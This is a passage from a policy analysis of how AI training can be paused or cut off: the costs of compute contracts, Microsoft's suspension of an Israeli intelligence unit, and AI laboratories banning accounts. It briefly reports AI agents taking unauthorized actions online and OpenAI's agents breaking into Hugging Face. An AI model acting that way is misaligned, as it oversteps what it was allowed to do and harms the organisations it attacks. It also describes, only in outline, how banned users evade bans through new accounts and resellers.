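This solution also works only if the danger lies in the next model. If Anthropic paused because it had found a danger in a model already on sale, it could hardly sell more of that model in response.

Anthropic could also rent the capacity to someone else, and SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google show that a market exists. It would probably need its suppliers' consent, and it might not get its money back. Patel (2026) argues in the podcast episode *Dylan Patel* that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else for compute because they earn more from it. If that is right, most other buyers would pay less than Anthropic does. The most likely exception is OpenAI, but renting it the chips would help a rival continue the kind of work Anthropic had just stopped.

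Resale would work worst in a pause that all the leading laboratories joined. They would all have spare chips at once, and the companies willing to pay the most would no longer need them. So a joint pause, which would do more for safety than one laboratory stopping alone, could leave each laboratory with a larger bill for unused computing. But the laboratories would be much less likely to lose customers to one another.

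Anthropic could ask its suppliers to deliver later instead. A supplier that was already behind schedule might be glad to agree, while one with finished data centers and loans to repay would want something in return. Anthropic also has some flexibility under what it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and places them in dedicated facilities. It secures the data center space early but delays committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", in its own words as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. This could reduce the cost of a pause planned a year or more ahead, but not the cost of one that began next week.

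### Laboratories have paused while the bills ran

Anthropic has already paused some of its work twice, which is the best evidence that these commitments don't prevent a pause. By early September 2026, it had joined OpenAI in temporarily halting some reinforcement learning, a form of training through trial and reward, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

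On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large dataset. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what people intend. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At the even rate used above, about $8 billion in payments would fall due over six weeks, and nobody has reported that a supplier agreed to waive any of it.

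It is hard to tell how much work stopped. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and chips for post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behavior. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Both could be partly right, since the delay may be sincere and still leave most of the chips busy. If so, it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would leave them idle.

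Anthropic doesn't cite its contracts when it explains why it won't stop AI development altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", citing the risk that authoritarian states will build AI first, the benefits of AI and Amodei's belief that Anthropic can build it safely. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it lost that belief. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* also describes less cautious rivals as the company's stated obstacle to pausing alone. Executives may prefer to talk about rivals than about debts, but Anthropic's cash suggests that in a short pause, losing ground to competitors would probably hurt the company more than its bills would.

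### Customers can leave much faster

A long pause would be harder to pay for because many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Roughly 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come. That is less than two months of revenue at its third-quarter rate and about 1 percent of what it has since promised to spend.

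During a 90-day pause, most customers would probably stay. The existing models would be no worse, and businesses that have built software around Claude would need time to switch. But if OpenAI or Google released a much better model in the meantime, customers could move some of their work to it the same day. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Anthropic was still developing models then, and a long pause could leave it much further behind.

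Anthropic also needs more than its present revenue to meet its commitments. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it told investors. In February, before Anthropic had signed several of its largest contracts, Amodei warned about laboratories buying compute on the assumption that revenue will grow tenfold in a year. If the growth comes a year late, he said, "then you go bankrupt" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). A year-long pause could easily cause that kind of delay.

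Amodei was explaining why Anthropic buys less compute than it might. At a conference in December 2025, he said the company planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. If Anthropic has kept to that policy, it has unintentionally left itself some financial margin for a pause. But that margin shrinks with each new commitment unless revenue grows just as fast.

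Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower rates if they sign multi-year, non-cancelable contracts with a minimum spend. This would make its income safer during a pause, at its customers' expense. A customer might object to paying a minimum for access to models that were no longer improving, and could ask for a right to leave if Anthropic stopped releasing new ones, which would penalize Anthropic for pausing.

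### Whether a safety pause can excuse payment

No known compute contract excuses a laboratory from paying while it pauses for safety or because a government orders it to. The rights to exit that Anthropic describes depend on what the supplier does. Zinner notes that the shortfall payments to Google and Amazon are subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. These could cover such pauses, but nothing public suggests that they do.

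A laboratory that stopped voluntarily would get little help from general contract law, because a party usually can't escape a contract by choosing not to use what it bought. A government order is a harder case. Commercial contracts often excuse a party when war, disaster or a government order prevents it from doing what it promised, but these clauses commonly exclude the duty to pay. American courts can also release a party if an unexpected event destroys the main purpose of the contract. If the government banned only the training of new models, a supplier could answer that the chips still worked and that Anthropic could use them to serve customers. It could also argue that Anthropic had foreseen such an order, since Amodei has publicly called for laws that would block the training of some models.

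The result could be different if the government ordered a data center to shut down. The supplier then couldn't deliver the computing power, and Anthropic would have a much better argument for not paying for it. Who bears the cost of a government-ordered pause may therefore depend on whether the order applies to the laboratory or to the data center.

The parties could settle this in advance, for example by agreeing to suspend the minimum during a pause and extend the term by the same number of days, so that the supplier received its money later. The supplier would still have loans to repay during the pause, and would probably charge more to cover the risk. It would also worry that a laboratory with disappointing sales could announce a safety pause to escape its bills. A supplier might accept the clause more readily if a regulator or an independent evaluator had to confirm the danger, but the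 laboratory would then have to wait for that decision to know whether it could stop paying.

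## Cloud providers suspending a customer for misuse

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which hold laboratories to their computing commitments, can also cut off a customer that breaks their published acceptable use policies. In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its terms by disabling services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry after press reports of mass surveillance. No cloud provider is known to have done the same to a leading AI laboratory.

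### What the press found

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit had moved recordings of millions of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The investigation drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained.

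The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

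AI was part of this work, though not the main part. According to SecurityWeek, the Associated Press had reported that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against its own AI targeting systems.

Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to collect civilians' calls. After publication, the Israeli army said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's own records soon cast doubt on the army's claim.

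### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft had already investigated the ministry once, after earlier press reports and employee protests. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

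The allegations in the August investigation were more precise, and nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The terms that bound the ministry included Microsoft's acceptable use policy and its code of conduct for AI services.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on September 25 that the review covered the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files. The company's records showed that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. This supported parts of the Guardian's account, but billing records can't show whether stored files contain phone calls. Smith thanked the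 Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Some of Microsoft's staff may have known more than its records showed. Its engineers had worked with Unit 8200 daily, according to one of the leaked documents. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the audio files were. In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the head of the subsidiary was leaving. Microsoft had been investigating whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

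Local staff are often well placed to notice misuse, but they may have the most to lose by reporting it because they depend on the customer's business. Microsoft has since given employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Its final report on the case, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, lists this as one of five changes, along with stricter checks before Microsoft signs national security contracts. None of the five would let Microsoft look at a customer's data.

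### What it switched off, and where the data went

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, 50 days after the investigation appeared. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft kept providing its other services to the ministry, including cybersecurity work and licenses for Office and Windows.

Microsoft said publicly only that it had found evidence for elements of the reporting and wanted to ensure compliance. It never said outright that Unit 8200 had broken its terms. But the Guardian's sources said Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials that the unit had violated them, according to an excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology* (2025). Microsoft's final report calls the decision a suspension, but nothing public suggests that it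 has restored the services.

Microsoft's decision probably came too late to interrupt the surveillance. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the data appeared to leave the country after the investigation came out, and that Unit 8200 had planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's final report also mentions a plan to use a competing cloud, without naming it. It is not publicly known whether Amazon received the data. By May 2026, according to Globes, the Israeli military's IT units had moved much of their other cloud work to Amazon and Google.

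Microsoft suspended service because of harm, which is not the basis for most of the stop rights in earlier sections. The suspension ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but a customer with several suppliers could apparently continue it.

Amazon and Google may not have the right that Microsoft used. They share a cloud contract with the Israeli government, called Project Nimbus. According to leaked documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the contract forbids them from imposing sanctions like Microsoft's, even if their own policies change. A Google spokesperson replied in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* (2025) that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, and that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract". The digital rights group EFF complains that Google has declined to clear up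 the conflicting accounts.

If the documents are accurate, Israel recognized early that it could be cut off and negotiated terms that removed the risk. An AI laboratory that spends far more on computing could ask for the same protection.

### What the standard terms forbid

The standard terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google cover suspension and AI in differing detail. The AWS customer agreement sets out the company's suspension rights in detail. AWS's acceptable use policy applies to every service, while a separate responsible AI policy covers only the AI services it provides. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* likewise applies to its AI services. Google's general cloud policy now also covers AI agents.

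| Provider | How it can stop a customer | Forbidden uses that bear on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Immediate suspension on notice, if it reasonably determines that the use is a security risk to its services or to any third party, could create liability, or materially breaches the contract; termination for any reason on 30 days' notice | Violating the security of any network or computer; encouraging violence or other serious harm; in its AI services, intentionally getting around safety filters, or having a weapon kill without human control |
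| Microsoft | Disabling particular services to enforce its terms, as in the Israeli case | In its AI services, any use that can harm individuals, organizations or society, including by applications that act autonomously |
| Google | Suspension, termination or both, under the customer's main agreement | Illegal activity; violating other people's legal rights; spreading viruses; unauthorized access to Google's own services |

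These rules mostly concern what a customer does to other people, and none mentions training a dangerous model. Microsoft's ban on harm to society is broad enough that it might cover such training, but it applies to Microsoft's AI services, which a laboratory that only rents chips to train its own model may not be using. Amazon's AI policy probably has the same gap.

Under Amazon's standard terms, suspending a customer by mistake costs Amazon little. The terms exclude liability for lost profits and unavailable services, and a suspended customer still owes whatever fees Amazon chooses to bill. But the leading AI laboratories negotiate their own contracts, whose suspension clauses are not public.

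### The case for making providers responsible

A contract that allows a cloud provider to suspend a customer for misuse does not oblige it to do so. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the law should give compute providers duties, so that they act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities, keep records and block suspicious payments.

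Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers secure models against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers report about their work, and sometimes enforce the rules by restricting access. For example, if the law required developers to report any training run above a certain size, a provider could use its own records to estimate how much compute a customer had used and whether the work looked like training. If the customer had reported nothing, the provider could tell the government, and could cut off access if the law called for it.

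Providers can make this estimate because they already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to measure the compute a job uses and to distinguish large-scale training from inference (running a finished model). Providers can't currently check what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

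This proposal would fix two weaknesses of the contract right. The trigger would be a compute total or a missing license, which is much easier to establish than misuse. The government would also decide the response in advance, so a provider would not have to choose between doing what it thinks is right and keeping its revenue. The most urgent cases would still require human judgment, though. One of the paper's examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, and compute totals alone would not identify such a system.

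The paper's case study relied on Executive Order 14110, under which the US government planned to make providers identify foreign customers and report certain training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The paper also warned that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight. The Israeli case suggests that a customer may not have to do so, since the reported destination was another American company.

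### Why a provider can't simply look

Contracts are the first obstacle because they limit how a provider can look for misuse. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide its services or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also reserves the right to investigate suspected violations, and customers agree to cooperate. AWS can therefore ask a laboratory questions, but it has little contractual basis for reading the laboratory's training code on suspicion alone.

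Amazon can see more when it runs the model itself. On Bedrock, its service for using AI models, it may scan for abuse automatically and, in limited circumstances, store or review a model's inputs and outputs, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. This helps Amazon catch customers who misuse a finished model, but it doesn't help with a laboratory that is training a new one on rented chips.

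Besides ordinary privacy, these promises have a good commercial reason. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so a laboratory that let its cloud provider inspect its training methods would be showing them to a competitor, and few laboratories would agree to that.

Encryption can prevent a cloud provider from reading a customer's content even if the contract permits a search. In confidential computing, the chip keeps sensitive data either encrypted or inside a restricted area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the owner of the machine can't read it. Confidential computing can also let an outsider confirm which code ran. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* therefore suggests that people may not have to choose between verification and privacy. Heim and colleagues also hope that customers could use confidential computing to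 prove facts about their work without revealing the rest, but they say this needs more research.

The US Constitution limits what the government could make providers do. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) sees serious First and Fourth Amendment problems if monitoring requires access to encrypted user data or forces companies to build ways to decrypt it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so it would not stop Microsoft from reading a customer's files under a contract that allowed it. The amendment would apply if a law ordered Microsoft to read them, because Microsoft would then be searching on the government's behalf.

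Billing records are easier for the government to obtain than content. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains. A cloud provider's record of chip hours seems fairly similar to bank records, though in 2018 the court declined to extend that reasoning to phone companies' records of their customers' locations. The First Amendment could matter if the government ordered a company to write decryption software. When the FBI wanted Apple's help to unlock an iPhone in 2016, Apple argued that such an order would be compelled speech.

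Under these limits, a government can still learn who is using compute, how much and roughly for what, which is the information Heim and colleagues mainly rely on. The details that would show whether a model is dangerous stay confidential. Microsoft was in a similar position with Unit 8200, since it could confirm how much storage the ministry used only after reporters had told it what to look for.

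### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. There is no known public record of any cloud provider suspending OpenAI, or invoking its terms against it, in response. *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud platform involved in the incident, as saying that Modal's own platform "wasn't compromised". The report mentions no action by Modal or anyone else against OpenAI.

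OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the attack, so it evidently didn't lose much computing power for long, though a provider may have complained privately.

The standard terms would have given a provider grounds to act. Amazon's policy forbids violating the security of any network, and its agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it. Under that agreement, OpenAI could not have excused itself by saying that the agents had acted without permission. Microsoft's code covers autonomous applications that harm organizations, and Google's policy covers agents and illegal activity. OpenAI's negotiated contracts may differ, and it is not public which of these terms, if any, applied to the computers it was using.

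The evidence was also far better than Microsoft's against Unit 8200, because OpenAI admitted what had happened. Microsoft had to piece together a case from its own business records while the Israeli army denied the story.

OpenAI's openness was also a reason for leniency. It had not intended the attack, and it published an account of what happened and promised better protections for future tests. AWS says it may consider a customer's "ability and willingness to comply" when deciding whether there has been a violation. A reasonable provider could have concluded that OpenAI should fix the problem and keep its service. It could also have left ChatGPT running and suspended only the computers used for internal testing until an outside expert had checked the repairs, though nobody is known to have tried this.

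A provider would have needed to know about the attack to stop it in progress, and OpenAI did not disclose it publicly until late July. The agents ran on models OpenAI had already trained, so the kind of monitoring Heim and colleagues describe would probably have shown ordinary inference. A contract term requiring a laboratory to tell its provider about serious incidents within a day or two might have been more useful than a longer list of forbidden uses.

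### When the provider is also an investor

Suspending Unit 8200 cost Microsoft relatively little. In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, at least 250 times as much. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a long suspension of OpenAI would cost it both fees and some of the value of that stake.

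Amazon and Google are in a similar position with Anthropic, which they both fund and supply, and Amazon has invested in OpenAI too.

A provider that wrongly suspends an AI laboratory could also lose the laboratory's contract. If Amazon cut off Anthropic over a danger that turned out not to exist, and refused to restore the service, Anthropic could argue that this unrepaired breach entitled it to leave its minimum-spend agreement. That would put a commitment of $110 billion at risk, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise Amazon to send a letter before suspending the service.

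The provider's other customers would also suffer. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its Copilot products, and Amazon and Google sell access to Claude on their own clouds. A provider that stopped all of a laboratory's work might also stop software that thousands of businesses use. A competing provider would be willing to take over the laboratory's business if it had enough chips.

The lack of public suspensions doesn't prove that cloud providers have no influence over the AI laboratories they invest in. An investor would lose heavily if a laboratory caused a disaster, so it has a financial interest in preventing one. It can also get information that an ordinary supplier can't. Microsoft, for example, has rights to OpenAI's models and could test them itself. A worried investor can call the chief executive, and if the laboratory then slows down, outsiders may never learn why.

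A private threat to suspend service works best when the laboratory believes it, and a laboratory knows how much its main supplier would lose by carrying it out. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, might be more willing to suspend service, but for reasons that have little to do with safety. A smaller provider with no shares in the laboratory would be freer to act, but it would achieve less because it could stop only a small part of the laboratory's computing.

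A legal duty to suspend would change these incentives. A provider that suspended a customer to comply with the law would have a strong defense against a claim for breach, and the laboratory couldn't avoid suspension by moving to a competitor with the same duty. Heim and colleagues want such duties to cover the computing that a company supplies to itself. Google trains its Gemini models largely in its own data centers, where no outside provider has a contractual right to suspend it.

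## AI laboratories cutting off their own customers

Cloud providers rarely cut off a large customer, but AI laboratories close accounts every day. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A laboratory can act more easily than a cloud provider because it runs the model, can examine what customers ask for, and can usually do without any one of them. Some of these bans interrupt cyberattacks or other serious harm and others protect the laboratory's business, but the same terms of service allow both.

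### From a blocked answer to a ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or another company's product. Enforcement can involve six steps, though Anthropic may skip most of them.

1. Anthropic's Safeguards Team looks for violations, largely with software. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from software that recognizes new ones.
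2. Safeguards may block or limit an answer while the customer waits. A block doesn't by itself mean that the customer broke a rule, and people who do legitimate security or biology work can apply for looser limits.
3. Anthropic may investigate. Its commercial terms oblige business customers to answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use Claude.
4. It may warn the customer.
5. It may slow the account down, limit it, suspend it or close it.
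6. A banned user can appeal, and Anthropic reviews its own decision.

At 63,000 bans a day, software probably makes most of the decisions.

Business customers have more protection on paper, because their contract requires Anthropic to give notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination, though not before suspension. But the usage policy lets Anthropic terminate access and doesn't mention notice. A company that permanently lost its account overnight could therefore argue that Anthropic should only have suspended it.

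Anthropic may also suspend a business customer if any of the customer's own users breaks the rules. It can limit the suspension to part of the service, but a company with thousands of users still has a good reason to police them itself.

### How sure a laboratory has to be

Laboratories set different standards of proof for themselves.

| Terms | Who is covered | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | All users | "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy" |
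| Anthropic's commercial terms | Businesses | "reasonably believes or determines" |
| OpenAI's terms of use | Individuals | "if we determine" |
| Thinking Machines Lab's use policy | Its customers | "in our sole discretion" |

Anthropic's usage policy used to set a higher standard for acting against users. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, quotes an earlier version that began "If we learn that you have violated". The new wording requires only suspicion, which makes it easier to stop a dangerous user early but also easier to ban an innocent one. A business customer could argue that its contract still requires a reasonable belief.

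OpenAI's terms for individuals also let it act against a use that "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", so danger to an outsider is enough by itself. Anthropic has to identify a rule that the customer may have broken, but its rules cover a wide range of conduct. Its policy forbids designing weapons, disrupting power grids and writing malware, but also spam, plagiarism, erotic chats and "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A ban by Anthropic is therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous the customer was.

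The laboratory can also change the list. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a revised policy took effect on November 12, 2026. The new policy forbids networks of fake websites meant to influence AI systems' answers, and drops a blanket ban on using Claude to target voters with personalized messages. Anthropic may also agree to different limits with government customers, as in its dealings with the Pentagon.

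### What the number of bans can show

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 1.45 million in the second half, according to the January 2026 edition. The number then rose nearly eightfold in six months. Anthropic has more users than it did, and it may also have become stricter or faced more fraud. The total doesn't separate bans for dangerous uses from bans for fake accounts or for living in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, so it can't show whether Anthropic stopped dangerous work more often.

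Banned Claude users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000 of them. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) that developers who had built their work around Claude were furious about a new wave of bans that autumn. The outlet took the low success rate as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one.

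The figures don't quite support that. Only about 3.5 percent of banned accounts led to an appeal, and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to file one, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the error rate from these figures. But Anthropic later judged that at least 42,000 of its bans over six months were wrong, and each of those users lost access in the meantime.

In its public misuse reports, OpenAI mostly counts networks, meaning groups of accounts that work together. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's, because it includes only the cases OpenAI chose to publish and a single network can have one account or hundreds. It also covers a narrower and more serious set of cases, such as cyberattacks, scams and covert influence campaigns.

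### The customers who paid

Many banned accounts probably never paid Anthropic anything, so the company's S-1 gives a better idea of what enforcement costs. In it, Anthropic estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for that period was $33.242 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

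That is a lot of money even for Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company's five largest customers together supplied about 25 percent of its revenue. That averages about 5 percent each, so the rule-breakers were worth at least as much as a typical top-five customer.

The estimate covers violations of every kind, and the filing doesn't break it down by type or name the customers. Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of the money came from distillation, which here means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This seems plausible, because distillation and unauthorized resale both require buying a great deal of Claude's output. A person seeking help with a weapon might spend only a few dollars, so the most dangerous customers may account for almost none of the $2 billion.

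Anthropic earned the money before it limited or ended the customers' access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that in August and September Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations and restricting accounts, and that it expects these customers' share of revenue to shrink. The filing doesn't include dates for individual cutoffs or the length of time a typical customer broke the rules before losing access. That delay matters for safety because a customer who pays for months before being cut off may already have what it wanted.

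The delay is also profitable, so Anthropic has little financial reason to shorten it. Its terms don't excuse customers from paying for use that it later finds to be forbidden. A laboratory that takes six months to detect a violation therefore earns far more from that customer than one that detects it on the first day. This doesn't mean that Anthropic was slow on purpose, and it told investors that detection takes time throughout the industry.

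Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth and make its results less predictable, but it didn't estimate by how much. Some of the customers who account for the 5 to 7 percent may change their behavior and stay, so that figure isn't a forecast of what Anthropic will lose. Losing all of them in the third quarter, when revenue was about $17.0 billion, would have cost it between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion.

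The loss in profit would probably have been smaller, because with fewer customers to serve, Anthropic could have cut back on renting expensive short-term computing power. Enforcing its rules therefore costs a laboratory less when it is short of chips than when it has idle data centers. Anthropic has committed to so much computing power that it could eventually have idle data centers.

### Two cutoffs aimed at OpenAI

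Anthropic's best-known cutoffs of 2025 had little to do with danger. In June, it cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, told a TechCrunch conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers.

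OpenAI's purchase fell through. In July another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy Windsurf and announced that the tool had full access to Claude again. Windsurf's product can't have become much safer in six weeks, but Anthropic's main rival was no longer about to own it. Competition is by far the best explanation for the cutoff, and the shortage of chips is a second reason. OpenAI's decision to drop Cursor in 2026 looks much the same, though OpenAI's stated reasons were more mixed.

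Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude at the end of July 2025. It told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in violation of its terms. Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI answered that laboratories routinely test each other's models, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use its models.

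Anthropic was enforcing a written rule when it cut off OpenAI, but the rule protects Anthropic's business and would apply to a laboratory no matter how careful it was. The cutoff could have made AI slightly less safe, because OpenAI had used its access partly to compare how the models responded to prompts about subjects such as self-harm, according to Wired. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which reduced that risk.

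### Companies under Chinese control

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China. It had already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

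Anthropic's stated reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that Claude could end up helping a hostile military. It also worried that these companies would use distillation to advance their own models and compete with American ones. The security and competitive reasons are hard to separate because a stronger Chinese laboratory is both a security concern and a commercial rival.

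The law seems to have mattered less. Anthropic presented the rule as its own policy, and there is no public evidence that the US government had ordered it. In June 2026, by contrast, a direct order imposing export restrictions made Anthropic suspend two of its models for all customers.

The ownership test is much easier to apply than a test of how dangerous a customer is, and customers can't easily dispute who owns them. But ownership is only a rough guide to risk. A harmless game studio in Singapore loses access if a Chinese company owns 51 percent of it. A surveillance firm with a 49 percent Chinese stake passes the test, so the laboratory needs some other rule to cut it off.

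### Cyberattacks and influence campaigns

Bans for cyberattacks come closest to a safety brake. Anthropic told investors that in September 2025 it had determined with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-supported group was using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organizations. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the attribution is Anthropic's own. In its original account, Anthropic said it investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities.

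Danger was clearly the main reason for the bans. Anthropic had no competitor to weaken, though it could have acted solely because the attack was illegal. The group had already broken into a small number of its targets, so the bans limited the attack but did not prevent it. They probably cost Anthropic very little revenue, which made the decision easy.

Influence campaigns are usually less urgent. OpenAI has banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts for covert political campaigns, evidently also because of the danger to the public. Its October 2025 report concluded that the people it banned were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. After a ban, such a group loses a convenient tool but can still write its own posts or use another model.

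### The mixed case of distillation

Distillation is harder to classify than an attack on a power grid. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argued that models distilled this way were unlikely to keep its safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons.

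Anthropic repeated the argument in October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), and added that another Chinese laboratory, Zhipu, had copied the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If Anthropic is right about the missing safeguards, stopping distillation prevents harm, because far more criminals can use a copied model than could have used one banned account.

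But Anthropic would have wanted to stop the copying even without safety concerns, because distillation lets rivals match its products for a fraction of the cost. Its terms forbid training a competing model on Claude's output, even if that model has good safeguards. Its treatment of OpenAI suggests that it enforces its rules on competition against careful laboratories too. Anthropic may sincerely believe its safety argument but decide whom to cut off for other reasons.

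### Coming back under another name

A banned user can often open another account. The three laboratories' 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so banning any one of them would have barely affected its owner. For bans to work, Anthropic has to find the whole network, preferably all at once, before the operator notices and replaces the lost accounts.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids several ways around a ban, including creating a new account, borrowing someone else's, and giving access to a person Anthropic has banned. It also prohibits unauthorized resale, such as services that pass customers' requests through ordinary consumer subscriptions. Such a reseller may look to Anthropic like one subscriber when hundreds of people are using it, some in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. If Anthropic bans the reseller because of one dangerous customer, the innocent customers lose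 access too, and all of them, including the dangerous one, can look for another reseller.

These rules only help if Anthropic can detect evasion. It told investors that some users could return through replacement accounts, and that revenue from them could then continue or reappear. According to Zhou, Anthropic also admitted in the filing that third parties have circumvented its export controls. The uproar that 新智元 described also suggests that many people in China were using Claude despite the ban on serving the country, although some of the angry developers may live elsewhere.

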